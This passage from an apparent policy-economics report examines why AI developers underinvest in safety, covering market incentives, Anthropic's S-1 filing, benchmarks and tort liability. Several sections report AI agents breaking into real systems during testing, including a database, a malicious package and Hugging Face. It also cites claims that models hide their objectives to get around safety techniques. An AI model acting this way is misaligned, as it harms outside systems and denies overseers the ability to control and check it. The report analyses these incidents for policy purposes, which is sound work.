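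With one set of illustrative numbers, the model has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their computing power. Under Pinter's formula, the chance of a common loss is about 14% in the first and 99% in the last. With these numbers, the loss destroys 99% of output. The middle equilibrium is unstable because small errors in what agents expect of one another grow. The same economy can end up with little diversion or a great deal, depending on what agents expect of one another. If the risk were a little over 40% less sensitive to diversion, there would be only one equilibrium.

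An owner would pay for an agent that diverts less computing power, since diverted power produces nothing useful. This gives developers a private return on making agents trustworthy. But a lower chance of a shared loss benefits every company and household, and an individual buyer has no reason to pay for the benefit to others. Pinter finds that companies may not solve the problem by spending more on checking their agents. If they all do, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the improvement. Moving a little money from additional AI capacity to checking can make people better off.

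The real size of these effects is unknown. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values. Their central answers led to a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion, but adverse scenarios led to much greater losses. This method makes the assumptions explicit but does not measure how agents behave.

### Do buyers reward safety?

People who trust AI more are more likely to say they would pay for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey that asked people what they would pay for AI agents to do everyday tasks. The odds ratios for greater trust were 1.45 for willingness to make a one-off payment and 1.52 for a monthly one (a ratio of 1 would mean no association). Among those willing to pay, however, trust was not significantly associated with the amount.

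These are stated intentions, and the correlation doesn't show that trust causes people to pay. If it does, safety may bring developers more customers without allowing them to charge each one more. The survey also measured trust in AI generally. A developer that increases that trust also helps its competitors find customers, so even this commercial benefit is partly public.

Prices give a different kind of evidence. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested how often 30 models took harmful actions when they could operate software tools. More expensive models did so somewhat less often, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between price and harmful actions. (A correlation of −1 would mean that every dearer model was safer than every cheaper one.)

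| Price tier | Models | Median rate of harmful actions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39–27.55% |
| Low | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08–42.28% |
| Middle | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05–45.99% |
| Premium | 6 | 0.17% | 0.00–1.50% |

The premium models did well as a group, but at least one model in each of the low and middle tiers had a lower rate than the premium median. Expensive models are also usually more capable, so comparing list prices can't show whether customers are paying for reliability or capability.

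A sudden, public failure is a better test because it gives buyers new information about safety while the product stays much the same. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three similar incidents, which Alspach (2026) describes in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. One Claude model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

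If many buyers punish unsafe conduct, fewer businesses should have been paying these developers by the autumn. An index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment for AI during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). In May, before the disclosures, 41% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI (Begeek, *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels*, 2026). By October, the shares had risen to 44.8% and 40.6% (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

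So there was no visible loss of business customers. Begeek also reports that companies readily switch models for better performance, lower prices or data requirements, so this result is more informative than if they were locked in. But a customer who wanted to leave Anthropic over the incidents would have found that OpenAI, its largest competitor, had them too. The figures also can't show how many more customers each company would have gained without the incidents.

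Counting customers could also hide a loss of revenue, because a business that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends millions. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. A few large customers could therefore cut their spending sharply without moving the index. Heavy users' overall spending on AI rose, though. The top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), and $10,200 in October.

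Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly after the incidents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, after growing by 144% in the second. Price cuts and discounts explain only a small part of the slowdown. They reduced revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Growth of 144% in a quarter is also hard to repeat, and Kharazian finds that engineering teams, the main business users of AI, were spending less than at their summer peak. Some customers may have left over safety, but the revenue figures are not evidence that any did.

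Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, wanted to use Claude less. Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, reports that they wanted to rely less on other companies' AI, and both have their own AI products to promote. A customer's departure soon after a safety failure is therefore weak evidence that the failure caused it, unless the customer's reasons are clear.

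The incidents disrupted the developers' work even though customers did not leave en masse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and then Anthropic temporarily halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. A developer that expects to interrupt its training after an accident has a reason to prevent one, regardless of what its customers think.

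Anthropic also evidently believes that some safety measures can help it sell to businesses. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining customers' data. The system is a joint product because customers benefit from the confidentiality and the monitoring also protects outsiders. Its launch is evidence that Anthropic expects businesses to want these features, but not that they will pay more for them.

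Anthropic seems less confident that investors will reward expensive precautions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company prepared for its share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. This is one commentator's reading, but it is consistent with a market in which safety attracts money mainly when it also improves the product.

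## Which safety work developers pay for unprompted

If developers fund safety mainly when it also improves their product, they should pay readily for some kinds of safety work and hardly at all for others. The table ranks seven kinds by how much of their value the developer probably keeps. Nobody has measured these shares, so the order is a rough judgement based on who gains and how soon.

| Safety work | Who gains most | How soon | Developer's share |
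|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing unreliable behaviour | Customers | At once | Large |
| Protecting model weights | The developer, and anyone a stolen model could harm | At once | Large |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The public | Around the time of release | Medium if a government wants the results, otherwise small |
| Resisting misuse | Possible victims, few of them customers | From release | Small to medium |
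| Interpretability | Anyone who has to check a model | Probably years | Small |
| Publishing safety methods | Competitors and their customers | Months | Small |
| Aligning systems far beyond today's | Everyone | Unknown | Very small |

Many businesses want reliable AI. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% of organisations named unreliable answers and made-up facts as a top obstacle to adopting AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses.

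Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying and can try to remove its safeguards, so a theft would hurt the developer's business as well as the public. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026 and that the FBI then arrested the suspect. A spy might want weights, training methods or business plans. Losing any of these would hurt the company, so it has a business reason to look for spies, even without concern for the public.

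Few customers care whether a developer has tested its model's ability to break into computers, but a government may. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. The public launch followed on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A developer that expects such a request can sell sooner if it has good test results ready, so testing brings it a private return, though one that depends on the government's prompting.

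A developer can lose customers by guarding against misuse. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Fable 5 among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. If Anthropic kept customers' data to catch misuse, as its later work on monitoring without retention suggests, it was protecting outsiders at the expense of sales. Monitoring without retention should reduce that conflict.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, becomes more valuable to a developer when the model's behaviour is no longer a good guide to its aims. Anthropic has told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company in that position has a reason to pay for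 interpretability, but the research may take years, and a method that works on its models may well work on a competitor's.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some of their safety methods, even though competitors can then use them for free. Publishing may help a developer's reputation and recruiting, and a method that prevents a competitor's accident could spare the whole industry a backlash.

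Work on systems far beyond today's is the last kind of safety work that developers pay for unprompted, because the benefit is distant and nearly everyone shares it. Developers also perform worst in this area. In July 2026 the non-profit Future of Life Institute released a safety ranking of AI companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that the industry failed the ranking's measures of existential safety, which concern threats to humanity as a whole. AFP (2026) reports the same in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

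The private return on alignment may be rising. Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage Anthropic's own work before it harmed anyone else. This gives the company a strong reason to align the model it is about to use internally, but a much weaker reason to work on aligning a system several generations away.

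### What the spending figures cover

Published figures do not show how much Anthropic spends on safety. Epoch AI, a research group, put the company's total spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. Of that, $4.1 billion went to training models. The figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI could not separate out staff costs, let alone the cost of safety staff.

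Better accounts would only partly solve the problem of measuring safety spending. When one training run makes a model both more accurate and more likely to refuse a weapons request, there is no correct way to divide the cost between capability and safety. A $100 million run could count entirely as safety spending or not at all.

Safety experiments use chips that the company could otherwise use to serve customers, and computing power is expensive. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds that its compute spending is growing fourfold each year. A safety team's compute budget would have to quadruple every year to keep its share. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's move from a $974 million operating profit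 to a loss largely to the cost of extra short-term capacity.

Estimates of how many people work on safety are no more reliable. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people, but calls the underlying estimate rough. A count of safety roles also misses engineers who make products more reliable but don't have "safety" in their job titles, and developers have the most self-interested reason to fund their work. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements every day, which could show where the companies want to grow but not how many people they employ.

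Publications are easier to count. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collected the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and used a language model to sort them into safety, capabilities and other work. The samples were small, with 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. DeepMind's papers came from an index, while the other two samples came from company websites, where a post is closer to an announcement. Even if the model sorted every title correctly, the count would give a weekend's work the same weight as a year's work by fifty people, and it would leave out unpublished research.

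Independent scorecards measure conduct instead. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader set of tests and its work with various outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. These grades reveal little about spending, because a company can spend a great deal on safety and disclose almost none of it, or write an admirable policy cheaply. Reviewers also raised concerns about military work, which has no obvious connection to how much a company spends on safety.

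### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file an S-1, which describes its business and its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gives an unusual view of safety as both an asset and a cost.

Developers benefit from this work mostly by avoiding the losses that a failure would bring. Anthropic warns that misaligned models could undermine its research or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems and into the training of future models. Safety work that prevents this protects the company's own production, even if customers never hear of it.

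Taking positions on safety can also harm a developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Opponents in court might also use its public statements about AI risks against it. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and apply safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, sees a conflict between that commercial need and safety, which pressure from shareholders could worsen.

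The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Its length is poor evidence of concern about safety, because warning investors about a risk also helps protect a company from lawsuits if the harm occurs.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that harms appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. For example, the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow, as when a doctor leans too heavily on an algorithm. This makes the risk section a rough guide to private returns. If a harm is missing, Anthropic probably doesn't expect it to cost the company much, and so has little financial reason to prevent it. But the section is written for investors, so the omission doesn't show that the company is indifferent. Chakravorti, who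 created a public register of AI harms and so has an interest in the idea, wants a second document covering risks to the public.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Nolan and Mills describe its warnings as perhaps the wildest in any such filing. Both views can be right, because the warnings are extreme compared with those of an ordinary company but mild compared with the views of Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

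If Mowshowitz is right, the filing is better evidence about investors than about Anthropic's budget. A company that thought shareholders saw all its safety spending as good business would have every reason to publicize it. Playing it down makes sense if some of the spending is unprofitable, so the filing could understate how much Anthropic is prepared to spend.

### Why good public tests are scarce

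Every leading developer reports scores on public benchmarks, so one might expect them to pay for plenty of good ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* explains why they don't with a simple model. A system's score is

score = true quality + bias + noise/B

where B is the benchmark's validity, or how well it tells the best systems apart. If B halves, the noise doubles. Bias covers errors that more precision won't fix, such as a high score from a model that saw the answers in training.

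Tests lose validity as AI systems improve, because a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best systems can do. Leaks make this worse, and in the model a question that is half exposed loses half its power to distinguish between systems. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, lasted only eighteen months before AI systems beat the human score. Replacements have to be harder, and the experts who can write them are scarce and expensive.

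The benchmark's maker bears these costs but keeps only a fraction α of the value, so it stops adding questions when α times the social value of another question equals the cost of writing it. Suppose the first question is worth 100 to society, each further question is worth 1 less than the one before, and each costs 40 to write. The best benchmark for society has about 60 questions, but a maker that keeps half the value stops at about 20. If models improve and a hard enough question now costs 60, the best number for society falls to about 40, but the maker writes none because even the first question earns it only 50.

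These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured α for AI benchmarks. The prediction also applies less well to a developer's private tests, which inform its own decisions about what to release. OpenAI's strong grade for risk assessment suggests that a company will pay for such tests. Publishing the test questions would let outsiders check the results, but it would also let the questions leak into training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* therefore recommends keeping live questions secret while publishing the procedures, with independent oversight and steady public funding.

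### Could values explain the spending?

Developers may pay for safety because the people who run them care about it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasized commercial products too much over safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. A company interested only in profit probably wouldn't choose this structure, though it also gives the founders power.

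*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic also paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions in spring 2026. Earlier that year, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful military use.

*What could be more topical on the EAF* contends that Anthropic's leaders gave early supporters the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but later pushed it. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company kept a binding safety commitment when investors valued it at $4 billion and at $183 billion, but had dropped it by the time the valuation reached $380 billion. The timing suggests that money was the reason but can't show it, because competition and the models had also changed.

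Self-interest and concern for others can produce the same behaviour. *Anthropic has solved alignment* goes through the company's decisions and finds that self-interest could explain each one. In the example of the four developers, each supplies *a* + *g* units of safety, where *a* is its private return and *g* is what a safer world is worth to it, including its founders' concern for other people. A developer supplies 5 units whether *a* is 4 and *g* is 1, or *a* is 1 and *g* is 4.

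The two developers would behave differently if a cheap reliability fix reduced the private return on further safety work to zero. The profit-minded developer would cut its safety work from 5 units to 1, while the other would cut from 5 to 4. So how a company's safety work changes when it stops helping sales is more informative than how much the company does while it still helps.

Profit explains developers' spending on reliability and on guarding weights well enough, but it doesn't easily explain expensive work on distant systems, particularly if the company gives away the results and doesn't advertise them. Some such work exists, which is evidence that values also motivate developers, but the poor grades for existential safety suggest that values have not led them to do enough of it.

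Anthropic and xAI both sell language models, but Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's ranking and xAI failed. Differences in leadership or in customers could explain the gap, since Anthropic relies heavily on businesses. Between editions of the ranking, which appears twice a year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes are harder to attribute to values, because founders' principles rarely change that fast.

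Anthropic may eventually provide a cleaner test of whether founders' values sustain unprofitable safety work. Mowshowitz expects its founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. If spending on this work fell when the founders left, while the market stayed much the same, their values had probably been supporting it.

Employees' values are harder to separate from profit, because satisfying them can bring the company a private return. Suppose a $50 million safety research programme keeps 100 researchers from leaving, and replacing each would cost $1 million. The programme avoids $100 million in replacement costs, so it saves the company a net $50 million even if its owners care only about money. This return depends on the company needing those researchers, and it will shrink as models take over more of the research.

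## How liability turns outside harm into a developer's cost

A developer that wants only profit has little reason to protect people who will never buy from it. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can give it one. The developer cares about its expected damages, which are the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. A 1% chance each year of paying $500 million is equivalent to a cost of $5 million a year, so the developer gains from any precaution that costs less than it saves in expected damages.

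Askell and colleagues give an example in which this incentive was missing. Microsoft warned that facial recognition could help its users violate people's privacy or suppress political speech. Safeguards might cost a company more than they brought in if it was not liable for misuse, so Microsoft asked for regulation requiring every company to invest in them.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was.

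The American judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence test as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the resulting loss. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million accident to outsiders. A filter costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.4%. That prevents 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million a year in expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. A second filter at the same price would cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.2%, preventing only $1 million a year in expected harm, so the developer may leave it out.

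| Filters | Cost of filters | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer pays under negligence | Developer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5m | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| One | $2m | $2m | $4m | $2m | $4m |
| Two | $4m | $1m | $5m | $4m | $5m |

Both rules lead the developer to buy one filter, which is also best for society. This is a standard result in the economics of law, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the economist Steven Shavell for it. It assumes rational companies, full information and courts that make no mistakes.

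The rules differ in who bears the remaining $2 million of expected harm. Under negligence the victims bear it, so the developer ignores it when deciding whether to offer the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns $3 million a year before these costs. Under negligence the developer makes $1 million and launches the agent, although society loses $1 million. Under strict liability the developer would lose $1 million, so it does not launch the agent. Shavell distinguishes how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do, and negligence controls only the first well.

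Strict liability can also stop a product that society would be better off having, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes but keeps only part of the benefit will be too cautious. If the same agent were worth another $2 million to people who didn't pay for it, launching it would be worthwhile overall, but the developer would still lose money.

Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. A judge can ask whether a developer ran a well-known test before release, but can hardly judge how much interpretability research a reasonable company would have done. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil counts the need to prove negligence as one of two main failings of current American law. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American courts already apply strict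 liability to such activities because they are uncommon and can endanger others even when done carefully.

### The four developers again

In the earlier example, each developer supplied 5 units of safety, equal to its private return of 4 plus its gain of 1 from a safer world. The best amount for everyone was 28 units each. Each unit was also worth 20 to outsiders.

Suppose each developer is liable for a quarter of the outside harm that its safety work would prevent. Each unit of safety then saves the developer 5 in expected damages, so the developer supplies 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 units.

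| Share of outside harm the developer pays for | Each supplies | Supply ratio, everyone | Welfare loss per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 18% | 264.5 |
| A quarter | 10 | 36% | 162 |
| Half | 15 | 54% | 84.5 |
| All | 25 | 89% | 4.5 |

Making developers liable for a quarter of the outside harm removes 39% of the welfare loss, because the first extra units of safety cost the least. Weak liability is therefore worth more than the supply ratio indicates. It also raises supply more than the perfect agreement among developers described earlier, which raised it only to 8 units.

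Full liability still leaves the supply of safety 3 units short of the best amount, because each developer ignores the benefit to its three rivals. The rivals can't sue a developer for failing to make the industry safer, so closing this gap would take a subsidy or an agreement among the developers.

### Where the incentive leaks away

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Suppose the developer in the filter example has assets of $250 million, half the cost of an accident. Under strict liability, its expected damages are $2.5 million a year without a filter and $1 million with one. The filter would save the developer $1.5 million but cost $2 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the filter would save the full $2.5 million and the developer buys it.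 Negligence therefore works better than strict liability for judgment-proof companies, provided courts can tell which ones were careful.

Large technology companies can pay large settlements. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Meta settled claims over children's safety for $18 billion in 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts the figure at $16.7 billion and suggests that OpenAI could now go bankrupt. But a pandemic started by an AI-designed virus could cost trillions. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it, and in the four-developer example, liability for a tenth of the harm raises the supply of safety only from 5 units to 7. Insurance can increase the money available, though insurers also have limits. The prospect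 of a government rescue further weakens the developer's incentive to supply safety.

Victims also have to show who harmed them. Someone who loses their savings to a well-written scam can rarely tell which model wrote it. Even when chat logs identify the model, a person usually chose to act on its answers. A lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

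A developer gives less weight to damages it will pay years later. A company that expects to earn 15% a year on its money treats $100 payable in five years as about $50 today, unless the court adds interest. The managers who made the decision may also have left by then.

These reductions multiply. If victims can trace half the harm to a developer and recover compensation for half of that, the developer pays for a quarter of the harm. If delay then halves the value of the payments, the share falls to an eighth, and each of the four developers supplies 7.5 units. Legal fees and bad publicity have the opposite effect, and can make a lawsuit cost a company more than the harm cost the victims.

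A developer can expect to pay no damages for the worst outcomes, because nobody will sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or kills the potential plaintiffs.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages (a payment beyond compensation) for the risk the developer imposed on others.

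Suppose releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, none of which the developer would pay. The same release has a 1% chance of a near miss that does $5 million of damage. Ordinary compensation for the near miss has an expected cost to the developer of $50,000. Punitive damages of $1 billion after a near miss would add $10 million to that expected cost, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

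In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil's proposal could plausibly apply to this case. Ordinary damages would cover the cost of investigating and repairing the systems. Under the proposal, the court would also consider what harm the same failure might have caused in a more capable model.

A developer might respond by preventing near misses without preventing catastrophes. Suppose the developer in the example can spend $2 million on a patch that halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. The patch saves $5 million in expected punitive damages. A real fix that costs the same and cuts both risks by 30% saves only $3 million, so the developer buys the patch. Society also loses some of the near misses that would have served as warnings. Weil acknowledges this danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an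 Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on how much reducing that kind of harm also reduces the uninsurable risk. This correction is right in principle, but a court would have to know which failures share a cause with catastrophe, and researchers disagree about that.

Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the chance in the example were one in ten million, the right award would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. American constitutional law also limits such awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. Weil names the limits on punitive damages as the second main failing of current law. A $1 billion award also achieves nothing against a company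 that can't pay it. His framework therefore requires developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave (2026).

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law a smaller role, as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. This is a good argument for strict liability where victims can sue, but a weaker one for catastrophes, because his substitute for such suits works only if a near miss happens first and a court can interpret it correctly.

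### The suits against OpenAI

American plaintiffs are already testing ordinary tort law on chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, filed what their law firm, Edelson (2026), calls the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, which would make OpenAI strictly liable (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve such cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and lawyers have since filed more.

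In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on October 14, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines their complaints. These eight states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped with violence and suicide. They seek up to $50,000 per violation and restrictions on testing advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued, under its consumer protection laws. OpenAI says it has built protections for younger users that many competitors lack.

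The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Holding OpenAI liable for that claim is different from making it pay for the harm. A developer can avoid misleading anyone either by making its product safer or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper. The complaints cite, among other evidence that OpenAI put up a façade of safety, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A competitor that never made such a pledge can't be accused of breaking one.

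Early rulings have mostly let cases continue without settling who is liable:

- **Chatbots as products.** In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the wider question open, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.
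- **A murder and suicide.** In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.
- **An alleged stalker.** The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

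OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech in the Florida State University litigation. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow disputes this defence. If courts accept the defence, victims could lose even when they can prove that a chatbot's words caused the harm. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

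### New rules in Europe and America

The European Union is about to apply strict product liability to software, including AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, treats software as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, as long as it controls the software. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. If a country is late, victims generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company.

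The directive addresses one of the leaks by letting a court presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. But it leaves large gaps. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Only individuals can claim, so a business whose systems an agent breaks into would have to rely on other law. The directive also doesn't cover a model that escapes during internal testing, because the model is not yet on the market.

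That last gap revived an older debate about AI liability in the EU. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was enough. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that recent incidents have led lawmakers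 to worry that people and businesses are not fully protected when developers' experiments go wrong.

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers under federal law. The RISE Act would protect developers from many suits over AI used by professionals such as doctors, if they published details of how their models work. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

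### Do lawsuits change what developers do?

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raine family sued. A year later, in August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The timing fits the theory that lawsuits make companies more careful, but the deaths also brought bad publicity and regulators' attention, either of which could have had the same effect. A better test would compare safeguards against harms that led to lawsuits with safeguards against equally serious harms that didn't.

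In the stalking case, OpenAI suspended the man's account on April 8, when it says it first learned of the situation, and the woman sued the next day. The lawsuit therefore can't explain the suspension, but the court order that followed stopped OpenAI from reversing it. All these measures also concern people whose injuries a lawyer can connect to particular conversations. There is no comparable sign that fear of damages has led developers to do more about rare catastrophes.

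Liability could even make developers less willing to look for problems. A company that finds a danger in testing and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, while one that never looked can say it could not have known. A court may find the failure to look negligent, but it first has to decide how much testing was reasonable. Strict liability removes the advantage of not looking, since the company pays whether it knew or not. The company still has a reason to keep quiet about harm that victims haven't traced to it.

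The eight state suits illustrate this problem. They cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa's suit includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that a company's admissions can be used against it. Insurers may also discourage disclosure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists cases in which critics found that insurers encouraged customers to hide information.

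So far, the suits have not stopped disclosure altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported break-ins by their models in 2026, when OpenAI already faced many lawsuits. But those reports came before Iowa sued over testing, and nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they did not report.

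## How insurance prices safety, and where cover runs out

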